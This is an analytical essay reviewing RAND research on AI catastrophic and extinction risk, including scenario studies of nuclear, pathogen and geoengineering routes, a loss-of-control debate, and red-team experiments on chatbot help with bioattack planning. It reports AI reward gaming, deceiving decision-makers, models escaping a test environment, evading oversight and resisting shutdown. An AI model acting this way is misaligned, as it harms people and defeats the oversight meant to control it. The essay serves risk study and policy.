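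Willis and colleagues concluded that global catastrophic risk as a whole had been rising and would probably keep rising. They attributed the changes to new technology, weak international governance, stalled human development, and the ways the hazards affect one another. A pandemic might raise the risk of war, for example, and a war would make it harder to organize a defense against an asteroid. Their table of trends lists the risk from AI as increasing, but they wrote that the uncertainty is so large that it is hard to judge the change "with any confidence."

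The team's main database search returned 88 articles on AI and 16 on supervolcanoes, so the number of studies does not explain the difference in evidence. Geologists have identified 47 past supereruptions, but nobody has yet recorded an AI catastrophe.

### AI as an amplifier

Kalra and Lathrop treated AI mainly as something that makes other dangers worse, "like pouring gas on a fire," because, unlike an asteroid, it has no physical effect of its own. This can happen when a malicious person uses AI to cause a catastrophe, or when AI influences an important system in ways that conflict with what people want.

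The chapter's example of misuse is an experiment in which researchers rewarded a drug-discovery AI for toxicity, so that it designed new molecules for chemical weapons. Such a design is still a long way from a weapon, because somebody has to make the molecule.

AI can also fail without an attacker. In a *specification failure*, the goal that developers give a system does not fully capture what they want. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained a robot hand to grab a ball by having a human observer reward it when it appeared to succeed. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grab. In a *robustness failure*, a system malfunctions when it meets something unlike its training data. For example, some facial-analysis programs were trained on data in which over 80 percent of the faces were lighter-skinned. They misclassified up to 35.7 percent of darker-skinned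 women but no more than 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men.

Attackers can cause failures by tampering with a system's inputs, and in some experiments corrupting as little as 0.1 percent of the training data has been enough. Developers may not notice a fault until the system is in use, and retraining may hide the fault instead of fixing it. People also tend to trust automated answers too much.

Kalra and Lathrop applied these problems to the other hazards. They thought an AI was more likely to wrongly warn a leader of an incoming enemy strike than to launch nuclear weapons by itself. They also repeated Geist and Lohn's warning that a country might attack first because it overestimated its ability to find enemy missiles. An AI that maximized farm output might speed up deforestation if its developers gave forests no value. In finance, they cited the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440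 million in one day in 2012 because of a software glitch. They thought whether such a disruption became a global catastrophe would depend more on how fragile and interconnected society's systems were than on whether the AI had revolutionary abilities.

These examples are good evidence that the mechanisms are real but weak evidence about catastrophe, because the harm was small or someone stopped well short of causing any. Kalra and Lathrop accepted this. They described AI as an amplifier of catastrophic risks but found "simply inadequate evidence" that it would lead to a global catastrophe within 30 years.

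### The argument about takeover

Kalra and Lathrop were more skeptical about an AI takeover. They set out the usual argument, in which an AI becomes far more capable than people, has goals that conflict with theirs, and gathers power and resources that nobody can take back. They called the likelihood of a takeover over a century unknowable, but saw "no compelling evidence" that it could happen in the next 30 years. They also wrote that even if people lost control of such a system, it was unclear how a catastrophe would follow.

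They were right to ask for the missing steps. An emergency planner can't do much with the idea that a very clever machine would find a way to cause a catastrophe, and if planners accepted hazards without an explanation of how they would happen, they would have to prepare for anything anyone could imagine.

The 30-year claim is harder to defend. To support it, Kalra and Lathrop cited one article on AI consciousness and one paper arguing that the apparently sudden jumps in language models' abilities may be a mirage. Neither subject settles the question, because a machine might resist shutdown without being conscious, and an ability that grows smoothly can still become dangerous. The claim also fits poorly with their view that AI risk is deeply uncertain, since evidence for an unprecedented event would probably be lacking beforehand whether or not the event was coming.

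Other work with a RAND connection took the danger more seriously. *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress*, a paper in *Science* that RAND lists among its research, warned in May 2024 of "an irreversible loss of human control" and called society's response too weak for the progress many experts expected. Willis and colleagues still included "unaligned" AGI, meaning AGI whose goals conflict with people's, in their chart of the hazards, and they wanted more research and international cooperation to deal with it.

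### Options for reducing the risk

The AI chapter's two main aims are developing AI safely and using it safely. Its options include building trustworthy systems, keeping people in charge of high-risk decisions (especially those about nuclear weapons), monitoring how systems perform after release, and keeping the ability to modify them or roll them back. The chapter also lists pausing AI development until safety protocols are in place, which it describes as an option many people favor. The assessment's final recommendations do not call for a pause.

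For the government as a whole, Willis and colleagues recommended better risk assessments, a coordinated federal research program, and more international cooperation. They advised making detailed plans only for hazards with adequate evidence, such as small asteroids. For AI and other poorly understood risks, they suggested using scenarios and games to test a strategy against many possible futures. But in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) reported low expectations of comprehensive federal measures on AI within five to ten years, and advised decision-makers to consider steps that don't depend on the federal government.

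AI is the only one of the six hazards for which the assessment has no options for reducing the damage or recovering afterward. Kalra and Lathrop thought AI had too many undefined pathways to plan for. But if AI mostly amplifies pandemics and nuclear war, the vaccines, shelters and food stockpiles that the assessment suggests for those hazards would also help when AI made them worse.

### Judgment without a record

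Willis and colleagues gave two reasons for not focusing on probabilities. Evidence for many of the six hazards is sparse, and the hazards arise in such different ways that comparing them by a single number would obscure more than it clarified. They doubted that even a structured survey of experts would help with a very new risk, although RAND invented one such method, Delphi. AI risk is especially hard to estimate because much of it comes from AI making other catastrophes more likely, and some of those, such as nuclear war, have no credible baseline probability.

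RAND researchers reported estimates from other studies. In a 2022 survey of 559 machine-learning researchers, the median answer was a 5 percent chance that advanced AI's long-run effect would be extremely bad, for example human extinction. Similar surveys in 2016 and 2019 produced medians of 5 and 2 percent. In another study, 80 participants, 32 of them with expertise in AI, estimated a 5 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2050.

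Taken at face value, that last estimate would make an AI catastrophe by 2050 nearly 30 times as likely as a supereruption. But the eruption rate is based on geological deposits, while the AI figure is based on expert opinion, and there have been no AI catastrophes against which to check the experts' predictions. Willis and colleagues therefore had good reason to be cautious. An official with one budget for all six hazards still has to weigh AI against volcanoes, though, and without a published number will probably guess. The assessment also omits an estimate of the total risk over 30 years, which Congress had requested without the exception it made for individual threats.

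A literature review can still establish a lot about the separate steps that might lead to a catastrophe. It can document that AI systems exploit badly chosen goals, and it can identify the steps that still hinder an attacker, such as making a molecule after designing it. Researchers can then test those steps. A review can't show how often the whole sequence would occur, because that would require past cases or a well-tested model.

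The review's coverage of AI is also dated, because the team ran its database searches on September 11, 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT came out. Research on volcanoes from that year is still mostly current, but AI has improved greatly since then. The next report under the law is not due until 2033.

Finally, reviewers depend on existing research. When Kalra and Lathrop looked for work on what an extremely capable AI would have to do to cause a catastrophe, they found only "thought exercises." Some researchers who worked on the assessment later helped work out possible routes in RAND's 2025 study of AI and human extinction. One member of that study's team wrote in Scientific American that the team also doubted that estimates of the probability were of much use to policymakers.

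## The scenario study of whether AI could cause human extinction

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, in which Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon (2025) tried to work out the steps that Kalra and Lathrop had found missing. They asked whether an AI could use any of three methods of mass killing to kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist who studies technology policy, had proposed the project.

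Vermeer (2025) presented the work to general readers on May 6 in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He began with a statement signed by hundreds of researchers: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority." The statement listed AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, which Vermeer considered more real and tangible concerns. He dated it to 2024, but Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?* confirms that it came out in May 2023, two months after an open letter asked laboratories to pause giant AI experiments. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the signers included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

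### The hypothesis

Vermeer and colleagues set out to disprove a hypothesis that they expected to be true: "No scenario can be described in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat." They thought people were too adaptable, too numerous and too widely scattered for an AI to kill them all with any tool it might have. They defined an *extinction threat* as a course of events that would kill every human, so the collapse of civilization did not count. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried, not whether it would ever want to.

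Vermeer wrote in Scientific American that forecasters often put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at between 0 and 10 percent, but his team saw little use in such numbers. They have not become more useful since. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) collected estimates of AI "doom" ranging from about 10 percent to 99.99 percent. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, one of the forecasters, gave 10 to 20 percent and said that anybody who makes such an estimate is "just making a wild guess."

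These probabilities also don't always refer to the same outcome. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which just over half gave a probability of at least 10 percent to a loss of control that caused extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Somebody who expects people to lose power but survive could give the same answer as somebody who expects everyone to die. A detailed scenario avoids this problem, and it can also show a government which weapons, factories or laboratories to protect.

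One convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis, but the team could not prove it by ruling out scenarios, because they might always have missed one. The word "conclusively" also makes the hypothesis harder to refute. A scenario could look quite likely to work, and the hypothesis would still stand if a single step remained in doubt.

### Nuclear weapons

Vermeer and colleagues considered three ways AI might lead to the use of nuclear weapons, listed in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). Despite the article's title, the team worked through the scenarios on paper and did not run a wargame. A government might deliberately give AI a part in nuclear decisions. An AI might deceive the people who can order a launch, either with messages that make a strike seem necessary or with false technical data. Or it might take control without permission, probably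 through computer networks, at some future time when safeguards are weak.

According to ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), the team concluded that AI could not cause nuclear weapons to be used "at present" because command and control systems have strict safeguards. The team said this could change if governments brought AI into the decision chain or if an AI gained unauthorized access.

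But the conclusion about extinction doesn't depend on those safeguards. The team supposed that an AI could launch all of the more than 12,000 warheads held by the nine nuclear countries. To kill all of the roughly 8.2 billion people alive, each warhead would have to kill nearly 700,000 on average, and people are too dispersed for that. There are also too few warheads to irradiate all the world's usable farmland. Even if the AI targeted the places with the most fuel to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. Some people would probably survive the nuclear winter, the cold and dark caused by smoke high in the atmosphere, and could eventually rebuild the population. The team found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction."

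The warhead arithmetic is hard to dispute. The comparison with the dinosaurs is weaker, because it shows only that a nuclear winter would be milder than one event that caused a mass extinction. Nobody knows how much milder it would have to be for people to survive, although their ability to store food and move would help.

Other researchers disagree with RAND about nuclear war. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) reported on a Lancet study that named both as extinction threats this century but called their likelihood low. Anyone seeking to refute RAND's conclusion would need to explain how the last few thousand people would die after the explosions, fallout and failed harvests.

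A nuclear war started by AI remains a serious danger even if some people would survive it. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argued that today's systems could help start one by accident. These systems could overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis, speed up escalation and worsen ordinary errors of judgment. This resembles RAND's deception route, except that nothing is trying to deceive the leaders.

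### Pathogens

Pathogens came closer to meeting the team's test. Vermeer wrote in Scientific American that a disease that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people, while a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000 survivors, a disease would have to spare fewer than one person in 1.6 million. It would also have to reach nearly everyone, because even a disease that killed everyone it infected would leave more than 800,000 people if it missed one in 10,000.

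The team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably approach 100 percent lethality and that an AI could spread them quickly around the world. The main obstacle was that communities would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening, and the AI would have to find and kill them in some other way.

An AI would therefore need to obtain, design, produce and release the pathogens, and then act against the survivors. It would need human helpers or general-purpose robots to do the physical work. It would also have to keep running after the people who maintained it had died. The Sociable quoted the team's judgment that the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people were gone. This may be the strongest argument in the study, because the attack would gradually destroy the infrastructure the AI needed to finish it.

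The team could not determine whether this scenario was a likely extinction risk but wrote that it "cannot rule out the possibility." Vermeer's article made a slightly stronger claim, calling pandemics "a plausible extinction threat."

According to ABC News, the report described a biological attack overseen and carried out by humans, not by an autonomous AI, though it also said that recent progress in AI could transform the design of synthetic pathogens. If people would carry out most of such an attack themselves, the important near-term question is how much AI helps them, which researchers can test by experiment.

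### Geoengineering

In the last case, the team considered whether an AI could deliberately overheat the planet. Speeding up ordinary climate change would not be enough, because people would move to places where they could still live, such as near the poles. But some gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years, and industry can already make them in large quantities. Vermeer wrote that a few hundred megatons of these gases, less than the mass of plastic people produce each year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable for humans.

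According to the report, an AI could cause extinction with these gases only if it intended to, since nobody could produce so much of them by accident. It would also have to organize chemical manufacturing on a very large scale and hide its purpose, its actions and their effects.

The Sociable quoted the team's conclusion that this was "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis." The hypothesis rested on the idea that people are too adaptable and too scattered to wipe out. A remote island might protect someone from a pathogen, but not from an atmosphere that had become too hot everywhere.

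The falsification was only "potential" because the hypothesis is about AI, and the team admitted that it was "unclear how AI might be instrumental in causing this effect." People could in principle make the same gases without AI. The scenario therefore shows that a sufficiently powerful and determined actor could make the Earth uninhabitable, but not whether AI would make such an attempt more likely to succeed.

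The comparison with plastic also makes the job sound easier than it would be. Companies make plastic openly, in many countries, and have had decades to build the plants. Someone building a secret industry of comparable size would have to hide its factories, raw materials, electricity use and storage throughout production.

ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* ranked the threats differently from the study, describing nuclear war and climate change as unlikely routes to extinction and pandemics as a bigger threat. It is right about ordinary climate change but omits the scenario that came closest to refuting the study's hypothesis.

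### Four capabilities and their use as warnings

The team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction in any of these ways:

1. The objective of causing human extinction.
2. Control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants.
3. The ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and do not discover what it is doing.
4. The ability to survive and keep operating without human maintainers.

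Vermeer wrote that the attempt would fail if the AI lacked any one of the four. He also thought someone could plausibly build an AI with all of them, perhaps unintentionally, because developers were already trying to make AI more autonomous and had seen systems scheme and deceive.

If Vermeer is right that all four are necessary, governments can treat them as warning signs. They could watch for AI connected to weapons or major industrial plants, robots that can keep power stations and data centers running, and models that adopt destructive goals in tests. Deception is the hardest to monitor, because a model that successfully deceives its testers will look like one that can't deceive them.

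The claim that all four are necessary is probably too strong, however. The report's list of minimum abilities for geoengineering does not include survival without maintainers, because the gases, once in the air, would keep heating the planet for centuries even if the AI had stopped working. A human group that wanted extinction could also supply the objective itself and use AI for the parts it could not manage alone. The report allows for this by calling extinction implausible unless "an actor" is seeking it, but a government that watched only for an AI model with that goal would miss such a group.

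### Advice to governments

Vermeer recommended measures that would help with or without AI: fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most powerful greenhouse gases, and better surveillance for pandemics. He also supported investment in AI safety research, because the same work would reduce smaller harms that are more certain to occur. (He later studied how governments might counter a rogue AI.)

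These proposals are sensible and follow from the scenarios. If the gases are the most likely route to extinction, controlling them blocks that route no matter who the attacker is.

Vermeer's argument against shutting down AI development has less support in the study. He wrote that a shutdown makes sense only if people don't care much about AI's benefits, and that they should not give these up to avoid "a potential but highly uncertain catastrophe." But the team had not measured the benefits, and it had declined to estimate the risk because it considered such numbers unhelpful. Someone who thought the chance of extinction was 10 percent could care a great deal about the benefits and still want to stop. Vermeer needed at least a rough idea of the probability to reject that position.

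### Losing control first

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that works to raise public awareness of threats to humanity, published a reply the following month, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. The nonprofit objected that the RAND team had looked for a way to kill everyone directly, when an AI that wanted power would not need to. Conquerors seldom kill all their new subjects. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombing killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01 percent of the country's population of nine million. An AI might need even less violence if it spread persuasive falsehoods or stole money and hired people.

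The Observatory argued that once an AI was in control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. This is a serious objection because several of RAND's constraints depend on the AI having limited time or facing opposition. An AI that nobody could stop would no longer need to hide a chemical industry. It could make people build the robots that would replace them, and it could search for isolated communities for centuries. It could also have more warheads built, so the existing number would not be a fixed limit.

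The Dutch example proves less than the Observatory wanted. The German army had already invaded the Netherlands and had soldiers there to enforce the surrender. An AI would need some equivalent, and the Observatory said little in its reply about where it would come from beyond hacking, persuasion and hired help. People might also lose control only partly or temporarily. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which sorts published scenarios by degree, classed an AI-made pandemic as "bounded" loss of control, a category below "strict", though it assumed a death rate like that of the Black Death in Europe. If people can recover from some losses of control, an AI would not necessarily have unlimited time.

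A commenter on the Observatory's post defended RAND, arguing that the team had deliberately limited its question to techniques that could kill everyone and was not trying to reassure anybody about nuclear war. The commenter thought it unfair to criticize the team for leaving out a different subject.

It is a fair defense of the report, since a study can examine how an AI might kill everyone without examining how it might take power. The defense works less well for Vermeer's article, which uses the narrow result to argue against a shutdown. People who want to stop AI development mostly fear losing control of AI, so an argument against them has to address that possibility.

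The Observatory did agree with the RAND team's decision to study what AI could do instead of what goals it would have, because an AI capable of taking control would be dangerous whether its goals were wrong or someone used it maliciously.

### Combined methods and unfamiliar ones

The team examined the three methods separately but said that a capable adversary might realistically use several together. A pathogen might not need to kill more than 99 percent of people, for example, if nuclear weapons then struck the remaining population centers. The team also warned that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so the risk of extinction could stay high even if enough people survived at first.

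These admissions weaken the conclusions about each method taken separately. The conclusion about nuclear weapons depends on billions of people being scattered, and the doubt about pathogens depends on people surviving in isolated places. Neither accounts for an attack in which one method has already killed most of the people the other would have to reach. The few thousand survivors who might revive the species would also need to be lucky for a long time.

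*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a single "rogue AI" cannot represent all the dangers. It examines how AI's abilities, the ways people use it, institutions' dependence on it and inadequate safeguards could combine. Like RAND, it gives no probability, but it considers the permanent loss of human power as well as extinction, which makes its scenarios easier to complete. It challenges Vermeer's claim that none of the extinction scenarios could happen by accident, since several separate failures might add up to something no one intended. But because it is a conceptual analysis, it gives a reason to look for such accidents without showing that one would kill everybody.

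Methods that nobody has thought of are harder to deal with. The Observatory complained that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three familiar methods, and that the team was trying to predict the plans of something far more intelligent than its members. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, thought it likely that new technology would make even more devastating weapons possible. RAND's hypothesis covered any tool an AI might hypothetically have, which is too broad a claim to test with three examples.

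Another reader of the Observatory's post asked for the missing steps, as Kalra and Lathrop had. The reader argued that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools, so a critic should name one that works. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over the dangers of AI, conceded in September 2026 that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios."

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) answers a similar objection from the political scientist James Fearon by pointing out that something can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. That is true, but difficulty in imagining a threat isn't evidence for it either. The study's physical limits apply to any adversary, however intelligent, that uses the methods RAND examined, but not necessarily to one that uses other methods.

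### What "cannot be ruled out" means

The team wrote that it could not rule out extinction by pathogens, meaning that it had found no barrier certain to stop a capable attacker. It also had not found a complete route certain to work. These findings are consistent with a risk of one in a billion as well as a risk of one in ten.

The result also depends on the hypothesis the team started with. If the team had tried to refute the opposite hypothesis, that AI could be an extinction threat, that one would have survived too. The nuclear case would have counted against it, but the pathogen case would have been undecided and the geoengineering case would have supported it, at least in part. The team's failure to conclusively refute its original hypothesis is therefore weak evidence that the hypothesis is true.

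Vermeer's most defensible conclusion is that killing every human would be "very hard," though how hard depends on who is trying. The study identifies several of the enormous practical obstacles an attacker would have to overcome. To conclude that extinction is unlikely, one would also need to know how capable AI will become and how many people or machines will try to cause it.

### The missing capabilities in 2026

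AI has become much more capable since the report came out, which affects some of the four requirements more than others. The clearest change is in access to outside systems. Klare (2026), in *How AI Could Kill Us All*, describes how two OpenAI models escaped from a supposedly secure test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident on July 21. A digital library is very different from a weapons system or a chemical plant, but the models got through barriers that OpenAI expected to hold.

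Governments may also be removing some of the barriers. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, AI is being integrated into nuclear systems without the safety and security frameworks needed to manage it. RAND's statement that AI could not "at present" cause a nuclear launch therefore needs rechecking, but RAND's argument that the warheads could not kill everyone is unaffected.

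Klare took the Hugging Face incident as evidence that AI is likely to pursue interests of its own. The evidence for that is weaker, because OpenAI had set the models to carry out cyberattacks as a test, and they took that kind of task far beyond the permitted limits. This is alarming, since a model can do great damage without hating people, but it isn't the objective that RAND's scenarios require.

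On deception, Scribner cited the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which judged that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. The report came out before the Hugging Face break-in, so its judgment is somewhat dated.

Progress in biology also matters, but mainly for the early steps of the pathogen scenario. Klare mentions headlines about an AI that created viruses not found in nature. RAND already thought a sufficiently lethal combination of pathogens was probably possible, and its doubts were about reaching isolated communities afterward. Better design tools could make a terrible pandemic more likely without making those communities easier to reach.

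AI's ability to survive without people has probably changed least. The Observatory suggested that general-purpose robots might arrive soon, and one reader thought that drones could already do some of the work that RAND thought would require such robots. But spreading a pathogen is much easier than repairing power lines, replacing failed chips and keeping data centers cool for years, all of which AI still depends on people to do.

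## Experiments on whether AI helps people plan biological attacks

RAND began testing part of the pathogen scenario about two years before Vermeer and colleagues published it. In the summer of 2023, it had teams of researchers plan biological attacks on paper, some with the help of a chatbot and some without. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reported that the chatbots made no measurable difference. But by 2026, RAND was publishing tests in which AI systems designed DNA that worked in living bacteria.

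In October 2023, a preliminary report on that year's experiment described the method and gave examples of worrying chatbot answers, but it did not compare the teams. According to DailyAI, the report raised the possibility that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, "could assist in the planning and execution of a biological attack," and noted that the practical risk needed more research. The comparison followed in January 2024, when RAND announced it to newsletter readers in *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024).

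### Fifteen teams and eight judges

Mouton and colleagues wrote four scenarios that specified the attackers' aims, location, target and resources. The attackers were a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a terrorist faction trying to destabilize a region and a private military company. Twelve teams of three researchers, called red cells, played these roles. In each scenario, one red cell had only the internet, a second also had a chatbot that the study calls LLM A, and a third had the internet and LLM B. RAND assigned the red cells at random and did not name the models.

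The suggested team was one strategist, at least one person who knew biology and one who knew language models. Some members knew little about past biological attacks. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the task. They could use only English-language sources and could not use printed material or the dark web. They all received a short guide to chatbots that covered jailbreaking, which means wording a request to get around a model's safety limits.

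Three extra teams worked on one of the scenarios with a chatbot. Two of them, the crimson cells, had operational experience but little background in biology or language models. The third, the black cell, was very experienced with language models but had no background in biology or operations. RAND added it because the red cells were having trouble getting useful answers.

Eight experts scored the plans. Four biology specialists judged whether the biology would work, and four security specialists judged whether the attackers could carry out the operation. Both groups used a scale from 1, for an entirely unworkable plan, to 9, for a flawless one. They followed a modified version of RAND's old Delphi method, in which they met in person to discuss their first scores and knew who had given each one. Two of the eight worked at RAND.

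Mouton and colleagues calculated each plan's viability score by multiplying its two scores and taking the square root. A plan that scored 3 on both parts got a 3, while one that scored 5 and 1 got 2.2, although both average 3. This makes sense because attackers need both good biology and the ability to carry out the operation.

### No measurable difference

| Average score of the red cells | Internet only | With LLM A | With LLM B |
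|---|---|---|---|
| Number of teams | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Biological feasibility | 4.13 | 3.63 | 3.13 |
| Operational feasibility | 3.06 | 3.94 | 2.81 |
| Viability | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight red cells with a chatbot averaged 3.30 for viability, 0.22 points lower than the four without one. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if chatbots had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64 percent of the time. Researchers usually call a difference significant only if the p-value is below 0.05. Neither model made a significant difference on its own (p = 0.87 for LLM A and 0.25 for LLM B). The largest apparent benefit was a 0.88-point increase in operational feasibility with LLM A, but that could easily be chance too (p = 0.14).

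None of the plans was good enough to use. The experiment also covered only planning, and Mouton and colleagues expected the laboratory work to be harder.

The chat logs and interviews help explain the scores. LLM A refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to search engines. LLM B gave more information, but its users had to spend time checking it. One LLM B team said it was getting the information it needed, but its plan received the lowest score of any red cell.

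The crimson cells scored poorly, at 2.12 and 1.25. The black cell scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams. Mouton and colleagues credited careful reading of academic papers, and the members' skill at jailbreaking apparently contributed little. The black cell finished late, so only four experts scored its plan, and they skipped the joint discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. A drop of that size would have put the black cell in second place.

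That adjustment is more than twice the gap between the teams with and without chatbots, which indicates how noisy the results were. Mouton and colleagues concluded that a team's makeup seemed to matter more than whether it had a chatbot.

### What a null result from 12 teams can show

Mouton and colleagues estimated that an experiment this small could detect a difference of about one point. To detect a difference of 0.22 points, they would have needed ten times as many teams. The published scores give a 95 percent confidence interval that runs from about 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to 0.8 points better. So the chatbots might have improved the plans by most of a point, and the experiment would probably not have detected it. An improvement of that size is nearly the step from "significant flaws" to "multiple flaws" on RAND's scale.

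The result is therefore decent evidence that these two chatbots, with their safety limits in place, did not give a large advantage to people with internet access and a few weeks to work. It is weak evidence against a small advantage. It also provides little evidence about models without safety limits or models retrained to help plan attacks, because the teams did not use any.

In their headline finding, Mouton and colleagues went further than this, writing that planning a biological attack was beyond the "capability frontier" of 2023 models. But they also gave other possible reasons why they found no difference. The researchers playing attackers might have been poor stand-ins for real ones, or the study's design might have kept anyone from producing a workable plan. In either case, a more capable chatbot might also have made no difference. Elsewhere they were more careful, writing that their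 results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk."

The researchers had some historical support for thinking that the task is simply hard. A database of terrorism over the previous 50 years listed 36 attacks with biological weapons among 209,706, or about 0.02 percent (the study's figure of 0.0001 percent is an arithmetic error). The median number of deaths was zero. This record is weak evidence about the future, however, because AI might remove whatever had stopped earlier attackers, which was the reason for the experiment.

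Walsh (2024) wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that RAND might have overstated its result by announcing that language models do not increase the risk of an attack, when it had tested only planning. He also wanted to know which models RAND had used, and suggested comparing the reasons the plans failed, since two plans can get the same low score for different reasons.

Walsh compared the study with one by OpenAI, in which people worked alone to find the key information for a single scenario. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". Critics objected to a statistical correction OpenAI had applied, because without it the benefit would have counted as statistically significant. The results of the two experiments therefore agree less than their conclusions do, and in OpenAI's experiment even a 2023 model may have helped people somewhat to find information.

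### The charge of premature alarm

Some people thought RAND had raised the alarm before doing the experiment. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, responded to the October report by asking whether a would-be attacker knew how to do the hard laboratory work. DailyAI reported his complaint that RAND had oversimplified what it takes to make a biological weapon, and also reported that the same researchers had reached a much more reassuring conclusion three months later.

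Critics also complained more broadly that fear of AI-assisted bioterrorism was driving policy without evidence from controlled experiments. *Propaganda or Science*, an online essay, checked the citations on biological risk in a paper that argued for banning powerful open-source models. Apart from statements by Anthropic, which rested on data no outsider could see, it traced the evidence back to a single "experiment" with no control group. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism* suggested that fear of such attacks was possibly a significant reason for British and American moves on AI policy. The essay was about another organization's paper, and the commenter was discussing the fear in general. Applied to RAND, the criticism would be that its October report gave policymakers frightening examples before anyone knew whether a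 chatbot made the plans any better.

The January report does not mention this charge, but it contains a partial answer. Mouton and colleagues wrote that they wanted to move the discussion from anecdotes about bad chatbot answers to measurement. They judged that the troubling answers, some of which they reprinted, mostly matched what was already on the internet. They also defended studying the question, arguing that ignoring a threat because it seems alarming or improbable could give an advantage to people who mean harm.

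This defense works well for the experiment, and RAND did publicize a result that undercut its earlier warning. It works less well for the October report, because an example of a chatbot discussing a weapon can't show that the chatbot gives a planner any added help, and RAND was only months away from having a comparison that could show this.

The effect on policy is much harder to establish. On October 30, 2023, President Biden ordered companies to test whether their most advanced AI tools could help produce biological weapons. The RAND report had come out that same month, which left very little time for it to have influenced an order of that size. The report may have added to the alarm, but the worry predated it. Mouton and colleagues cited earlier warnings, including testimony to Congress by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

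### Brent and McKelvey's objection

Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND, that safety assessments like RAND's own were creating a false sense of security. They said the assessments relied on poor benchmarks and on a mistaken idea about *tacit knowledge*, which is skill that people learn by practice and supposedly can't get from written instructions. If that idea is right, a chatbot can explain a procedure perfectly and the reader will still fail. LeCun's question about laboratory work had relied on the same idea.

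Brent and McKelvey thought that much more of this knowledge could be put into words than people assume. They discussed a Norwegian extremist who carried out complicated chemical work while preparing an attack, and past efforts to write down laboratory procedures for working with viruses. They used these cases to list things that make a technical project succeed, all of which a language model can put into words.

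Brent and McKelvey asked three models from 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about producing a live virus in the laboratory, and judged the guidance accurate. They concluded that models could already guide a motivated person toward a biological weapon. They posted a first version of their paper on June 12, 2025, and RAND published its own version on December 31.

They have a point about tacit knowledge, since people do learn practical skills from good instructions. Their evidence on AI is weaker. Conversations with a chatbot show what it can explain, but not that a beginner could follow the explanation or would do better than somebody with a search engine. Mouton and colleagues had designed their experiment to avoid relying on this kind of evidence. Still, the two studies don't strictly contradict each other, because the 2024 models were better than the 2023 ones and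 one study measured plans while the other judged instructions.

RAND's president, Matheny, shared the alarm. Unpublished's *AI Is Making It Easier to Build a Biological Weapon* (2025) quotes an article in which Brent, McKelvey and Matheny said that biotechnology, boosted by AI, "has made it simpler than ever to produce diseases." They acknowledged that some groups still lacked access to the right laboratories but thought those barriers were breaking down. Matheny also gave Congress similar warnings.

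### Beginners in a real laboratory

A trial in the summer of 2025 came close to testing Brent and McKelvey's claim directly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes how researchers randomly assigned 153 beginners to use either the internet or language models while attempting real laboratory tasks that stood in for steps in making a virus. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know which group each participant was in.

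Among people with language models, 5.2 percent (about four people) completed the whole series, compared with 6.6 percent (about five) of those with the internet alone (p = 0.759). The experiment was much larger than RAND's and tested hands-on work rather than planning. Its result counts against the idea that good instructions are enough to turn a beginner into a virologist in a few weeks.

But so few people in either group finished that the trial provides little evidence about whether models helped those who came close. It also provides no evidence about trained biologists, who might need help with only one or two steps.

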